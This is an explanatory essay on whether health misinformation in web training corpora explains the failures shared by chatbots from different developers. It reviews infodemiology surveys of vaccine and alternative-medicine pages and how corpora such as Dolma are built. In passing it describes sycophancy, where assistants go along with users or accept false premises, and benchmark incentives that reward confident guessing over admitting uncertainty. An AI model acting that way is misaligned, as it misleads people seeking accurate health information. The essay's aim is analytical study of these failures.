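# Does the prevalence of misinformation in web text drive shared failures across language models?

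## The question and its three candidate answers

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek run on these models, and many people use them like search engines, including for questions about their health. The companies that make these chatbots compete and keep much of their engineering secret, yet their products go wrong in similar ways. In February 2025, researchers put health questions to five chatbots for an audit in the journal *BMJ Open*. They judged half of the answers problematic and found no significant difference in overall quality among the five, according to the journal's publisher, BMJ Group.

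Language models may share failures because they all learned from the same bad text. Every large developer trains on web pages, and the web contains many falsehoods about vaccines, supplements and alternative cancer treatments. It is harder to say whether this explains the failures that chatbots share, because developers also use similar methods to turn a raw model into an assistant, and their assistants share some habits of phrasing.

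### From web page to answer

To make a chatbot, developers first collect text by crawling the web, which means downloading its pages automatically and in bulk. They then clean the text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they filter out harmful content, delete duplicates and try to improve the coverage of different topics and sources. The text left after filtering and mixing is the training corpus. Because it is a processed sample of the web, its share of false health claims may be higher or lower than the share a person sees while browsing.

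In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict each piece of text in this corpus from the pieces before it. When a prediction is off, the training procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the actual continuation more probable. Nothing in the procedure marks a sentence as true or false. The result is a base model, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat as an approximation of the distribution of text in its corpus. Given the opening of a text, a base model tends to continue in the same vein, whether the text is a forum post praising homeopathy or a clinical guideline.

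Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example requests paired with good answers. Next, people or automated graders rate competing answers, and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. For tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics, they also use reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Some developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a shortcut called distillation.

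The finished model then goes into a larger system with a chat window, safety filters and often live web search. Search gives web misinformation a second path into a chatbot's answers. A chatbot can repeat an error from a page it just retrieved, even if its training corpus had no errors, so a test with search switched on mixes errors from training with errors from retrieval.

Outsiders can rarely check the first path directly. Some developers are open about their methods, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes transparency about training data as limited and inconsistent. Much of the evidence therefore comes from smaller models with public corpora, or from the behaviour of commercial chatbots whose training data outsiders have not seen.

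### What counts as a failure

Misinformation here means claims that contradict the best available evidence, whether or not anyone means to deceive. *Defining Misinformation and Related Terms in Health-Related Literature*, a review of definitions in health research, found general agreement that misinformation may or may not be intentional, whereas disinformation is deliberate. *Health misinformation*, a research protocol, lists as a strength of evidence-based definitions that they allow a claim's accuracy to change as the science does. A claim can therefore be credible when a developer crawls the page but refuted by the time a researcher tests the chatbot.

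A chatbot can fail on the same piece of misinformation in three ways. One example is the refuted idea that an alkaline diet cures cancer. If asked whether the diet cures cancer, the chatbot may say yes, and so assert a false claim. If asked *how* the diet cures cancer, it may discuss acidity and tumours without objecting to the question, and so accept a false premise. A question that takes a claim for granted in this way is a presupposing question. People ask such questions in earnest. *The “Loci” of Misinformation and Its Correction*, a study of online mental-health communities, has a separate category for requests for help that rest on incorrect assumptions.

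The remaining failure is harder to catch because every sentence in the answer is true but their arrangement misleads, so a test that only checks individual statements would miss it. Asked for an overview of cancer treatments, the chatbot may list chemotherapy and the alkaline diet one after the other, with a few accurate remarks on each, and leave the reader to suppose that they are alternatives. The main case is false balance, in which the answer presents a refuted claim and an established one as though they had comparable support. *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025), from the National Academies, the United States' scientific advisory body, defines misinformation broadly enough to include this. Its definition covers information that "asserts or implies" claims at odds with the weight of accepted evidence.

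A shared failure occurs when models from different developers answer the same question wrongly, or in the same faulty way.

### Three causal claims

Each candidate explanation predicts what would happen if someone changed one part of the process and left the rest alone.

The explanation from pretraining text holds that models fail alike because their corpora contain the same false claims in similar proportions. The relevant quantity is the support ratio: among the documents that take a side on a disputed claim, the share that endorse it. Lower the support ratio, repeat the rest of the training unchanged, and the failures should become rarer. (Researchers have a name for false answers with this origin, imitative falsehoods.)

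According to the post-training explanation, the shared failures arise after pretraining, because developers use similar example dialogues and rating schemes. These may reward an assistant for agreeing with its user or for answering when it should object. The tendency to go along with what the user says or seems to want is called sycophancy. If this explanation is right, changing the examples or ratings would remove the failures even if the base model stayed the same.

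The response-style explanation attributes shared failures to habits in how models answer: length, use of lists, confidence, hedging, and readiness to answer. It assumes that the model has the right information but that the form of the answer obscures it. If so, changing only the form would correct the answer.

Style, the last explanation, is largely a product of post-training, the one before it. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared successive versions of models from two openly documented post-training pipelines. Many of the differences between the models in formatting and in opening and closing phrases became pronounced during supervised fine-tuning, and later stages enlarged some of them and shrank others. Style still needs its own tests, because comparing a model before and after post-training can show that its answers got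 worse without showing whether the model's information changed or only its presentation. Asking for the same fact in one word and then in an essay can separate the two.

The style explanation also requires the models to share the habit that causes the failures. Qiu and colleagues scored 18 models on a scale where 1 means that answers from two different models differ no more than two answers from the same model, and 0 means that they differ as much as randomly chosen answers. The use of lists scored 0.70, while opening and closing phrases scored only about 0.1. Between 2024 and 2026, the models also grew more alike in their use of lists and less alike in their closing phrases. Lists and paragraphing are therefore more plausible causes than opening and closing phrases, though none of the study's 25 measures captures hedging or false balance, which probably matter more for health answers.

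If one of the explanations were the whole story, it should leave a recognisable pattern in four comparisons.

| Comparison | Pretraining text | Post-training | Response style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and the assistant made from it | The base model already favours the false claim | The failure appears or grows after post-training | The assistant is right in a short answer and misleading in a long one |
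| Topics with much and with little false text | More failures where the support ratio is higher | Little difference between equally hard topics | Little difference between topics; more failures where the question invites a long list |
| Direct and presupposing questions | Failures on both | Failures mainly on presupposing questions | Correct facts on both, with the correction buried |
| Different developers | Similar failures wherever corpora are similar | Failures follow the post-training method | Failures follow habits of form and change with instructions about format |

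This kind of table is modeled on an experiment in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025). The experiment paired two base models with two sets of fine-tuning dialogues and trained each of the four combinations three times with different random settings. It then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". Models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same dialogues did, suggesting that the biases came more from pretraining than from fine-tuning. However, the two base models differed in size and architecture as well as in corpus, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining text. It also may not apply to claims about vaccines, which are quite different from cognitive biases.

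Real results may not fit the table neatly. Web pages contain plenty of loaded questions followed by answers that accept their premises, so a base model could learn to accept false premises by imitation, without any sycophancy from post-training. Comparing a base model with an assistant can also mislead, as an experiment on metaphors in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) illustrates. Llama 3.1, a base model, produced varied images when completing a plain sentence about time. When a cheerful assistant's greeting came before the same sentence, 87% of its metaphors described time as a river. Two other base models, OLMo 3 and Qwen3, mostly described it as a thief. The preference existed before any post-training, but it emerged only with an assistant-like prompt. A false health claim could likewise seem to come from post-training when the model had learned it from the corpus.

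### Why a common failure does not identify its cause

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) skips such comparisons and argues from the agreement between models. It found that models from four developers made similar errors about the history of the world's scripts, and it attributed the errors to web text on the ground that the models differ "in essentially every respect except one", their common source of training text.

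That premise is too strong. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, interprets a similar finding more carefully. Spiro asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for probabilities on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already settled, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Spiro lists overlapping training data, similar post-training on human ratings and similar architecture as possible causes, and leaves separating them to later work. Distillation is another possible cause, since a model that learns from another model's answers can pick up its mistakes without seeing the web page they came from.

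Developers also optimize for the same benchmarks, the standard tests used to rank models. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular ones and found that nine mark answers right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess never scores worse than "I don't know" and sometimes scores better. Companies that tune their models for such tests will all tend to produce models that guess confidently, whatever their training data contains.

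Another candidate answer is that some facts are simply hard to learn. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would produce errors even on a corpus with no false statements. Their example is birthdays, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Every developer's model will make errors on facts of this kind. When the researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, they got three different wrong titles. This is a shared failure by the definition above, but misinformation about the dissertation is an unlikely cause.

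The three titles differed, and agreement on the *same* wrong answer would be a better sign of a common source. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this agreement on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. This is strong evidence that the errors are not independent, but weaker evidence that false web text causes them, because some wrong options are more likely to be chosen for reasons unrelated to the web, and the study did not test training data as a cause.

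The format of a test can also artificially increase agreement between models. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for common patterns in the errors of 24 models and found that the largest, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. The preference stayed with the letters when Ali rotated the options, and the pattern depended on a single small model. Free-form answers look alike partly because they address the same prompt in the same language and at similar length. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas and found a median similarity of 0.72 on a common measure whose maximum is 1.

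### Two claims that are easy to run together

Much of the confusion about web misinformation comes from treating two claims as one. The weaker claim is that false text in a corpus can cause a model to fail. Kalai and colleagues accept it without argument, citing the programmers' motto "garbage in, garbage out". Establishing it requires adding false text to a corpus and observing more false answers from the model.

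The stronger claim is that the prevalence of false text explains which failures models share. If so, among equally difficult questions, models from different developers should fail together on topics where the support ratio is high and not on topics where it is low. An experiment with added falsehoods cannot establish this on its own. Suppose half of the documents about one refuted claim endorse it but every chatbot rejects it, while only a tenth of the documents about another endorse it but every chatbot repeats it. More false text might still make matters worse in both cases, but prevalence would be a poor guide to what chatbots get wrong.

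The supposition is plausible. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Developers have the most reason to work on the notorious ones, which may well be those with the most false text behind them. A preliminary analysis by Fortier and colleagues also found that frequency in the pretraining corpus could not by itself predict where a model's outputs converge. They studied metaphors, which are neither true nor false, so the result provides little direct evidence about health claims. But it does mean that inferring that a claim is common in models' answers because it is common in the corpus requires separate evidence.

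## Surveys of health misinformation on the web

The pretraining explanation assumes that the web holds a lot of false health text. Most of the evidence on how much comes from infodemiology, the study of health information and misinformation online. The field aims to inform public health and public policy, according to a 2009 definition quoted in *Interests of Google users in information pollution terminologies* (Cruvinel et al., 2025). Infodemiologists therefore mostly design their samples to find out what a patient or a worried parent will come across. Anyone who uses their figures to guess what a language model learned from is using them for a different purpose.

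To estimate how common misinformation is, researchers choose one or more search queries and save the first results, often between 20 and 200. They discard dead links and irrelevant pages, then read the rest and code each page as, for example, "positive", "neutral" or "negative" about vaccines, or as "credible" or "non-credible". In some studies, two people code the same pages and report how often they agreed. The estimate is the share of pages in the bad category. Published estimates range from 0% to more than 90%, and much of that variation comes from decisions the researchers made at these steps.

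### Searches about vaccines and autism

The claim that vaccines cause autism is convenient to survey because the science is settled and a coder can usually tell whether a page supports or rejects it. A 1998 paper by Andrew Wakefield in *The Lancet* made the claim famous, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010. Earlier surveys of vaccine pages had widely varying results. One American study found a negative tone on fewer than 10% of 89 websites about the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine, while another found that 41% of Google results about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine were anti-vaccine.

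*Fake News or Weak Science?* (Arif et al., 2018) cites both figures and reports a larger survey, conducted between June and September 2017. The researchers searched for "vaccines" and "autism" on eight national versions of Google, in six languages, and took the first 200 results from each. After exclusions, they had 132 to 194 pages per search. They classed a page as vaccine-negative if it supported the link with autism or discouraged vaccination, and as positive if it promoted vaccination or denied the link. Neutral pages included news stories that only reported the controversy.

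In seven of the eight searches, between 12% and 24% of the pages were vaccine-negative. In the Arabic search, 7.5% were. The positive share ranged from 43% to 70%. The paper gives no support ratio, but its counts allow a rough estimate. Across all eight searches, 744 results were coded as positive (they rejected the claim or promoted vaccination), 384 as neutral and 225 as negative. That is more than three positive results for each negative one. Negative results made up 17% of the total and 23% of those that took a side. The three English searches probably returned some of the same pages, so these counts probably include some pages more than once.

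*Online Information of Vaccines* (Ghezzi, Bannister and colleagues, 2020) examined only the first 30 results for "vaccines autism" but compared many search engines. In English, Google.com returned no vaccine-negative pages. Engines other than Google returned between three (Ecosia) and 16 (Mojeek), or 10% to 53% of the results. For some local versions of Google, the share was up to 10%. The table compares the two studies.

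| Search | Arif and colleagues: negative share of first 200 on Google | Arif and colleagues: negative pages in top 10 | Ghezzi and colleagues: negative pages in first 30 on Google | Ghezzi and colleagues: negative pages in first 30 on Bing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (google.com) | 16.6% | 0 | 0 | – |
| English (UK) | 19.7% | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| English (Australia) | 15.5% | 1 | – | – |
| French | 19.6% | 1 | 0 | 6 |
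| Italian | 11.5% | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Spanish | – | – | 3 | 5 |
| Portuguese | 24.2% | 2 | – | – |
| Mandarin | 19.0% | 2 | – | – |
| Arabic | 7.5% | 3 | – | – |

The measured share of vaccine-negative pages can depend heavily on how many search results are examined. In the 2017 search on google.com, 17% of the first 200 results were vaccine-negative, but the first of these ranked 43rd, so a researcher who stopped at 30 results would have reported 0%. Arabic results had the lowest vaccine-negative share overall but the most vaccine-negative pages in the top ten. The top ten matter most for public health, since few people read further, but rank may not matter at all for a training corpus, because a crawler can fetch a low-ranked page as easily as the first.

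The choice of search engine also matters, though the alternative engines are less independent than they look. Ghezzi and colleagues found that up to 70% of the results from Ecosia and Swisscows overlapped with Bing's, and that Ecosia and Qwant often returned the same pages. Google instructs its quality raters, in published guidelines, to look for expertise and scientific consensus on health pages. If its ranking follows those guidelines, its top results are a sample already filtered against misinformation.

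### Alternative medicine and the choice of query

Arif and colleagues also recorded whether a page promoted complementary or alternative medicine. Only 1% to 5% did, but between 50% and 100% of those, depending on the search, were also vaccine-negative. They took this as a sign that people who use alternative medicine see more arguments against vaccines. When they pooled the searches, pages that mentioned alternative medicine were significantly more often vaccine-negative, but this finding rests on very few pages. Outside the Mandarin and Portuguese searches, alternative medicine came up on no more than 2% of the results, or about four pages per search. Commercial sites, some of which sell "natural products", also tended to be vaccine-negative, including five of the seven on google.com.

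All of these pages came from a query about vaccines and autism, so a site that sells herbal remedies and never mentions vaccines had little chance of getting into the sample. Cassa Macedo, Oliveira Vilela de Faria and Ghezzi (2019), in *Boosting the Immune System, From Science to Myth*, instead searched Google for "boost immunity" in November 2018. They read 185 of the first 204 results, a third of them from commercial sites. Diet appeared on 77% of the pages, vitamins on 67% and supplements on 36%. Vaccines appeared on 12%, ranking 27th among the 37 ways to boost immunity that they recorded, and no page opposed vaccines or expressed doubts about them.

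The two results are compatible. The few pages that promote alternative medicine among those already discussing vaccines and autism tend to be hostile to vaccines, while most pages about immunity in general don't mention vaccines. Many of the immunity pages recommended only ordinary measures such as eating fruit and vegetables, so they are an imperfect test of alternative medicine. Still, they cast doubt on treating wellness text in a corpus as anti-vaccine text.

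The immunity pages also contain omissions that a support ratio would not measure. A page that recommends vitamin C against colds but leaves out the flu vaccine takes no side on whether vaccines work, so the ratio excludes it. A model trained on many such pages might answer a question about boosting immunity with diet tips and omit vaccination, even if none of the pages opposed vaccines.

Researchers can also choose queries because they lead to misinformation. For *Medical Misinformation in Polish on the World Wide Web*, Chlabicz and colleagues (2024) first asked 121 doctors what false medical information they heard from patients. Another team of doctors turned the answers into search queries and kept the 274 that turned up unreliable websites on DuckDuckGo. The researchers entered these into BuzzSumo, a tool that finds web pages and counts their likes, shares and comments on social media.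 They kept text pages with at least ten of these engagements and examined the ten most popular for each query. This left 161 pages with medical content out of 8,552 for 2021, and 105 out of 6,404 for 2022.

This is a sensible way to find the falsehoods that doctors should prepare for, but it probably overestimates how much Polish health text is false, because the study left out queries that led only to reliable pages. The engagement threshold could bias the estimate in either direction, since the unshared pages it excludes might be dull official leaflets or obscure blogs.

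### Popularity and time

In this Polish sample, 57% of the 2021 pages about COVID-19 were non-credible (43 of 76), compared with 24% in 2022 (6 of 25). For vaccination in general, the share fell from 40% (10 of 25, though 42% in the abstract) to 30% (3 of 10), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Weighting the COVID-19 pages by engagement makes the non-credible share much higher in 2021 and much lower in 2022. In 2021, non-credible pages drew 197,100 of the 221,301 engagements, or 89%. In 2022 they drew 2,145 of 18,264, or 12%, which is half their share of the pages. Chlabicz and colleagues suggest that moderation by the big technology companies helped, and that people were also losing interest in the pandemic. The two effects can't be separated with these data. The number of pages probably matters more for training a model than the number of engagements, unless developers select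 pages by popularity.

Browsing records give much lower figures. Lyons and colleagues tracked more than 1,000 American adults for four weeks, according to the University of Utah's *Online exposure to medical misinformation concentrated among older adults* (2026). About 7% of the health sites in their data had low credibility, and these sites received 3% of all health-related visits. Only 13% of participants visited one of these sites, and a tenth of participants accounted for more than three quarters of the visits to them. These figures are weak evidence about how much misinformation is in corpora, because a page with few visitors can still end up in a corpus.

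The year of a survey can affect its results as much as its method does. *Dynamics and triggers of misinformation on vaccines* (Brugnoli, Delmastro and Gupta, 2025) followed 682 Italian news sources on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube from 2016 to 2021. Sources with a reputation for spreading misinformation produced 31.7% of the items about vaccines before the pandemic and 11.2% during it. Their share fell even though their output rose almost fivefold, from 7,567 items to 36,980, because reliable sources increased their output about eighteenfold.

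Whether matters got better or worse depends on what one thinks a model responds to. If sheer quantity of false text does the damage, the pandemic made things worse, and if the support ratio does, the pandemic probably made things better. A corpus also accumulates text over many years. One that took in all six years of this Italian material would have a questionable share of 12.6%, close to the pandemic figure, because most of the items date from then. (These shares describe who published an item. A sound article from a questionable source counts as questionable, and a false one from a reliable source does not.)

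### What the coders count

Pope and colleagues (2026) reviewed how health researchers use the term "misinformation" and found disagreement about which problematic content counts and how to identify it when the evidence is uncertain. These differences can greatly affect prevalence estimates.

Arabic had the lowest share of negative pages in the vaccine survey, at 7.5%. But Rasheed, Ababneh and Al-Habsheh (2025), in *First insight into oral health misinformation in Jordan*, found misinformation on 193 of 320 Arabic pages about oral health, or 60.3%. They took popular Jordanian searches from Google Trends, such as "causes of dry mouth", and collected pages published between 2019 and 2023. Dental topics may attract more bad advice than vaccines do, but the two studies also counted different things. Arif and colleagues judged each page's overall stance on one question, whereas Rasheed and colleagues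 flagged a page if it contained any misinformation, including claims that merely lacked current evidence, such as that peppermint tea treats gum inflammation. Under this rule, an otherwise sound article with one unsupported home remedy counts the same as an article that is wrong throughout.

Borderline pages are hard to classify even when the question is narrow. Ghezzi and colleagues coded a page as vaccine-negative if it called for more studies of vaccines and autism, because earlier research had shown that readers take this to mean that nobody has proved vaccines safe. The rule makes sense for studying the effect on readers but less sense for pretraining, where a model that learns from the page learns to predict a call for research rather than the claim that vaccines cause autism. The two coders in each language also disagreed on 10% to 17% of the pages before a third person helped resolve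 the disagreements, and some of the differences between search engines are no larger than that.

Estimates of misinformation vary most in research on social media. *Prevalence of Health Misinformation on Social Media* (Suarez-Lledo and Alvarez-Galvez, 2021) reviewed 69 studies from before March 2019, in which the share of misinformation ranged from 0% to 98%. The review counted claims based on anecdotal evidence as misinformation, and some of the studies looked for posts that promote anorexia, which are harmful but need not state anything false. Even among studies of vaccine videos on YouTube, the share ranged from 11% to 65%. *Quality, reliability and popularity assessment of Turkish YouTube videos on human papillomavirus* (2026) found anti-vaccine content in only 1.9% of videos about HPV and its vaccine, while 58.5% explicitly recommended vaccination. The 2021 review left out studies of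 ordinary websites, so its figures can't fill gaps in the website surveys. It is also unclear how much of a video's content would reach a text corpus.

Surveys of websites about alternative cancer treatments often rate quality instead of stance. *Assessing the quality of complementary, alternative, and integrative medicine website information* ran six search terms on Google in four English-speaking countries in January 2023 and took the first 20 results each time, 480 in all. It kept the pages with consumer information about alternative cancer treatments. A preprint with the same design, *Assessing the quality of complementary and alternative medicine website information for cancer*, identifies the rating instrument as DISCERN, a 16-item questionnaire for judging the quality of health information. *Quality Assessment of Online Complementary and Alternative Medicine Information Resources*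 used a modified version of DISCERN, with scores from 1 to 5, to rate eleven websites.

A score of this kind cannot be turned into a support ratio, because a page may describe a treatment clearly, name its sources and still be wrong about whether the treatment works. For example, Arif and colleagues used a simpler checklist, which scored each page on whether it gave its author, date, owner and references, and found no difference in score between pages for and against vaccines. The cancer surveys also kept only pages about alternative treatments, so they leave out all the other pages that discuss whether these treatments cure cancer, which a support ratio would need for comparison.

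### From search results to training text

These surveys all measure the health misinformation a searcher or reader might come across. None of them samples a training corpus or estimates what share of all web pages or words is health misinformation.

A view's share of pages could differ greatly from its share of words. If the 225 vaccine-negative results in the 2017 searches were, on average, three times as long as the 744 positive ones, they would contain 48% of the text that takes a side, about twice their share of the pages. If they were a third as long, they would contain only 9%. Copies raise a similar problem. An article published on a hundred sites may appear once or many times in search results, and its weight in a corpus depends on how thoroughly the developer removes duplicates.

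The mix of websites also matters. In the British search, 40% of the blogs and other unaffiliated pages were vaccine-negative, compared with 7% of news pages and none of the government pages. A corpus with more blogs than Google's results would probably have a higher share of vaccine-negative text, and one with more news a lower share. The mixes can differ partly because sites that block AI crawlers drop out of new corpora but can stay in search results. Filtering by the reputation of the source would help only up to a point. The coders judged a 2002 paper in *LabMedicine*, an Oxford University Press journal, to be vaccine-negative, yet it was the second result in the same British search and was still second six months later.

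Google is not available in mainland China, so Arif and colleagues ran their Mandarin search in Singapore. They warn against extending the result to the information available in mainland China. The survey therefore gives little idea of what a Chinese developer would collect from Chinese websites, which matters for any comparison between developers.

Researchers can't close these gaps just by coding more pages, because reading is slow and a corpus is enormous. Counting keywords is faster but can give badly misleading results, because pages that refute a claim have to mention it. In the 2017 searches, thimerosal, a vaccine preservative that features in many claims about autism, appeared on 37% of the positive pages and 36% of the negative ones. Aluminium was a better marker, appearing on 3% of the positive pages and 25% of the negative ones, but nobody would have known that without reading the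 pages.

To test whether prevalence explains which failures models share, researchers would need support ratios for many topics, measured in the same way. The Polish study comes closest because it used one procedure for several topics. By the counts in its table of pages, the non-credible share in 2021 was 57% for COVID-19, 40% for vaccination, 18% for cardiology and 17% for cholesterol and statins. (The text gives 11% for cholesterol and statins, apparently because of a wrong total.) A year later, all four shares were between 24% and 30%, and COVID-19 had gone from the highest to the lowest. Predictions of where chatbots would fail would therefore rank COVID-19 first if based on the 2021 figures and last if based on the 2022 figures.

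## Counts of false health claims in training corpora

The share of false health claims in a corpus depends on which pages the developer collects, what it filters out and how much weight it gives to the rest. Most commercial developers don't disclose these decisions, but the non-profit Allen Institute for AI has published the text of Dolma, the English corpus used to train its OLMo models. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney et al., 2024) describes how the corpus was made.

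### From crawl to corpus

About 81% of the tokens in Dolma (the words and fragments of words that language models process) come from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived web pages since 2007 and provides the archive for free. The archive holds more than 250 billion pages, yet it is only a sample of the web. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), Common Crawl's main crawl engineer calls it "very, very small" compared with the number of web addresses that exist.

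Suppose Common Crawl has archived a blog post arguing that vaccines cause autism. The post has to get through these steps to enter Dolma.

| Step | What it removes | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Language filter | Pages that are probably not in English | 61.7% of the data |
| Removal of very common paragraphs | Mostly page headers and menus | About 70% of paragraphs |
| Deduplication by address | Repeat visits to the same page | 53.2% of documents |
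| Deduplication by text | Identical documents at different addresses, and empty ones | 14.9% of the documents left |
| Quality rules | Text that does not look like prose | 15.2% of characters under one set of rules, 22.7% under another |
| Content filter | Sentences resembling hate speech or sexual content | 5.5% to 7.3% |
| Deduplication by paragraph | Repeated paragraphs, such as bylines | 18.7% of paragraphs |

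No step checks whether the text is true, and the quality rules apply only to its form. One rule deletes any paragraph that doesn't end in punctuation, so a hospital's bulleted list of side effects could lose most of its lines while a fluent but false post about vaccines passes. Soldaini and colleagues point out that the name "quality filter" is misleading because people may take it as a judgement of how informative the text is. They also tried a much stricter content filter, which produced better models in tests but removed about a third of the text. They chose the lenient version because they needed the text.

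Deduplication probably affects the support ratio more than the filters do. Dolma keeps only one copy of an article that many sites publish word for word, but if a hundred bloggers reword it, Dolma can keep all their versions. Some other corpora are deduplicated less thoroughly. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) examined ten corpora and found that about half of the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the corpus behind Meta's first LLaMA models, were duplicates.

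Developers then mix the web pages with other sources. In the version of Dolma that Soldaini and colleagues describe, Reddit posts make up 2.9% of the tokens, scientific papers 2.3%, and Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks 0.14%. They dropped Reddit comments with fewer than three votes, which mildly filters for popularity. The Polish survey showed that popularity can favour either side, depending on the year. Some developers also repeat sources they value. More than 60% of the documents in the Pile, another open corpus, are duplicates, mostly because its makers deliberately oversampled. A model trains on a repeated document several times, so a support ratio calculated by counting each document once can misrepresent what the model learned from.

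### Sites that turn crawlers away

A website owner can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers should skip which pages, though compliance is voluntary. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) notes that the number of websites blocking AI crawlers rose sharply from mid-2023. If reliable sites block crawlers more often than unreliable ones, misinformation will make up a larger share of what a new crawl collects.

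In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026) tested whether reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. They used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news sources for bias and accuracy, to compile lists of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the entire site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Including working sites without the file lowers the shares to about 58% and 7%. The gap is recent. The share of reputable sites barring an AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced its crawler GPTBot, to 50% by January 2024.

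Common Crawl's crawler matters most here because so many developers use its archive. In May 2025, 48.3% of the reputable sites barred it, compared with 3.1% of the misinformation sites. If one in ten news sites in a pool spread misinformation, and Common Crawl skipped every site that barred its crawler, misinformation sites would make up about 17% of those left.

The real effect on corpora is probably smaller. Older crawls still contain the pages that publishers now withhold, and Dolma's crawls date from between 2020 and the first half of 2023, before most of the blocking. Some sites also refuse requests outright, whatever their robots.txt file contains, and the two groups sometimes do so at similar rates. About a quarter of each refused requests labelled as coming from ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler. Developers can also buy content that they aren't allowed to crawl. According to *Facts Fade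 Fast* (2025), OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on material from data partnerships, including paywalled content. Filtering out unreliable sources could narrow the gap further.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine training data, so their figures can't show how these effects balance out. They also studied only news sites, so neither group would include a supplement shop's website or a hospital's patient guide.

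### How much the corpora have in common

The pretraining explanation also depends on how similar different developers' corpora are. They certainly have related origins. *Common Corpus* (2025) finds that nearly all language models since GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) have followed that model's recipe of processing a great deal of Common Crawl, then adding books and other digitised text. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation count in which at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 used filtered versions of its archive. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) describes the archive as "arguably" a foundational building block of the field.

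Open corpora also reuse text from one another. *RedPajama* (2024) lists several corpora derived from the first RedPajama corpus, including SlimPajama, which is a cleaned version of it, and Dolma, which reuses parts of it. Both RedPajama and Dolma contain text from C4, an early corpus that Google researchers filtered from Common Crawl. Elazar and colleagues found that half of RedPajama's unique documents come from C4. *Zyda* (2024), which describes a corpus made by combining the main open datasets, reports that many documents appeared in more than one of them.

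Teams that work separately also end up with some of the same text. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) compared Arabic web corpora and found that two of them, C4 and CulturaX, shared more than nine billion tokens of near-duplicate text. But common origins don't guarantee much overlap. Elazar and colleagues found that documents from C4 made up only 0.04% of mC4-en, an English corpus about ten times larger that they had expected to contain all of C4.

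Two corpora can have similar proportions without sharing pages, however, and the support ratio depends on the proportions. The best early evidence on this comes from Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each question in a trivia set, they counted the documents in each of five corpora that mention both the question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. They then ranked the questions by this count and compared the rankings across corpora. The rank correlations were between 0.87 and 0.97, where 1 would mean the same order in both, so a fact that is common in one corpus is nearly always common in the others.

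Nobody outside the companies can repeat this count for commercial corpora. According to *Facts Fade Fast*, Meta described the 15 trillion tokens behind Llama 3.3 only as "a new mix" of public data, Mistral gave no details for its 24-billion-parameter model, and OpenAI gave no breakdown by source for GPT-4o. *Common Corpus* reports that recent models with published documentation were trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens, at least six times the size of Dolma. The additional text may have quite different proportions.

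### Document counts and factual recall

Kandpal and colleagues counted documents to explain which facts a model knows. The largest model they tested, BLOOM, has 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It answered about 25% of questions correctly when its corpus had around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

The researchers tested in two ways whether rare facts are simply harder. People who could read the background text did best on questions with few relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on all of C4 and once after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents and hardly changed on those that had had few, which the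 model had rarely answered correctly anyway. This is good evidence of a causal link, although the counts were rough, since only a third of a sample of 300 documents marked as relevant contained enough information to answer the question.

Those models are several generations old, but Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) found the same pattern in medicine. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, they asked models to expand clinical shorthand, such as "AFIB" for atrial fibrillation, and compared the models' accuracy with the number of documents that use each abbreviation in its clinical sense. On one of their two test sets, the rank correlations were between 0.56 and 0.72.

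A model's accuracy was no more closely correlated with counts in its own training corpus than with counts in the others. For Alpaca, a chatbot built on a LLaMA model, the correlation was 0.56 with counts in RedPajama, the open imitation of LLaMA's corpus, and 0.64 with counts in Dolma. (The RedPajama counts were partly approximate because its search index was unavailable.) Jia and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the corpora. That similarity also means that such correlations can't identify which corpus a model learned something from.

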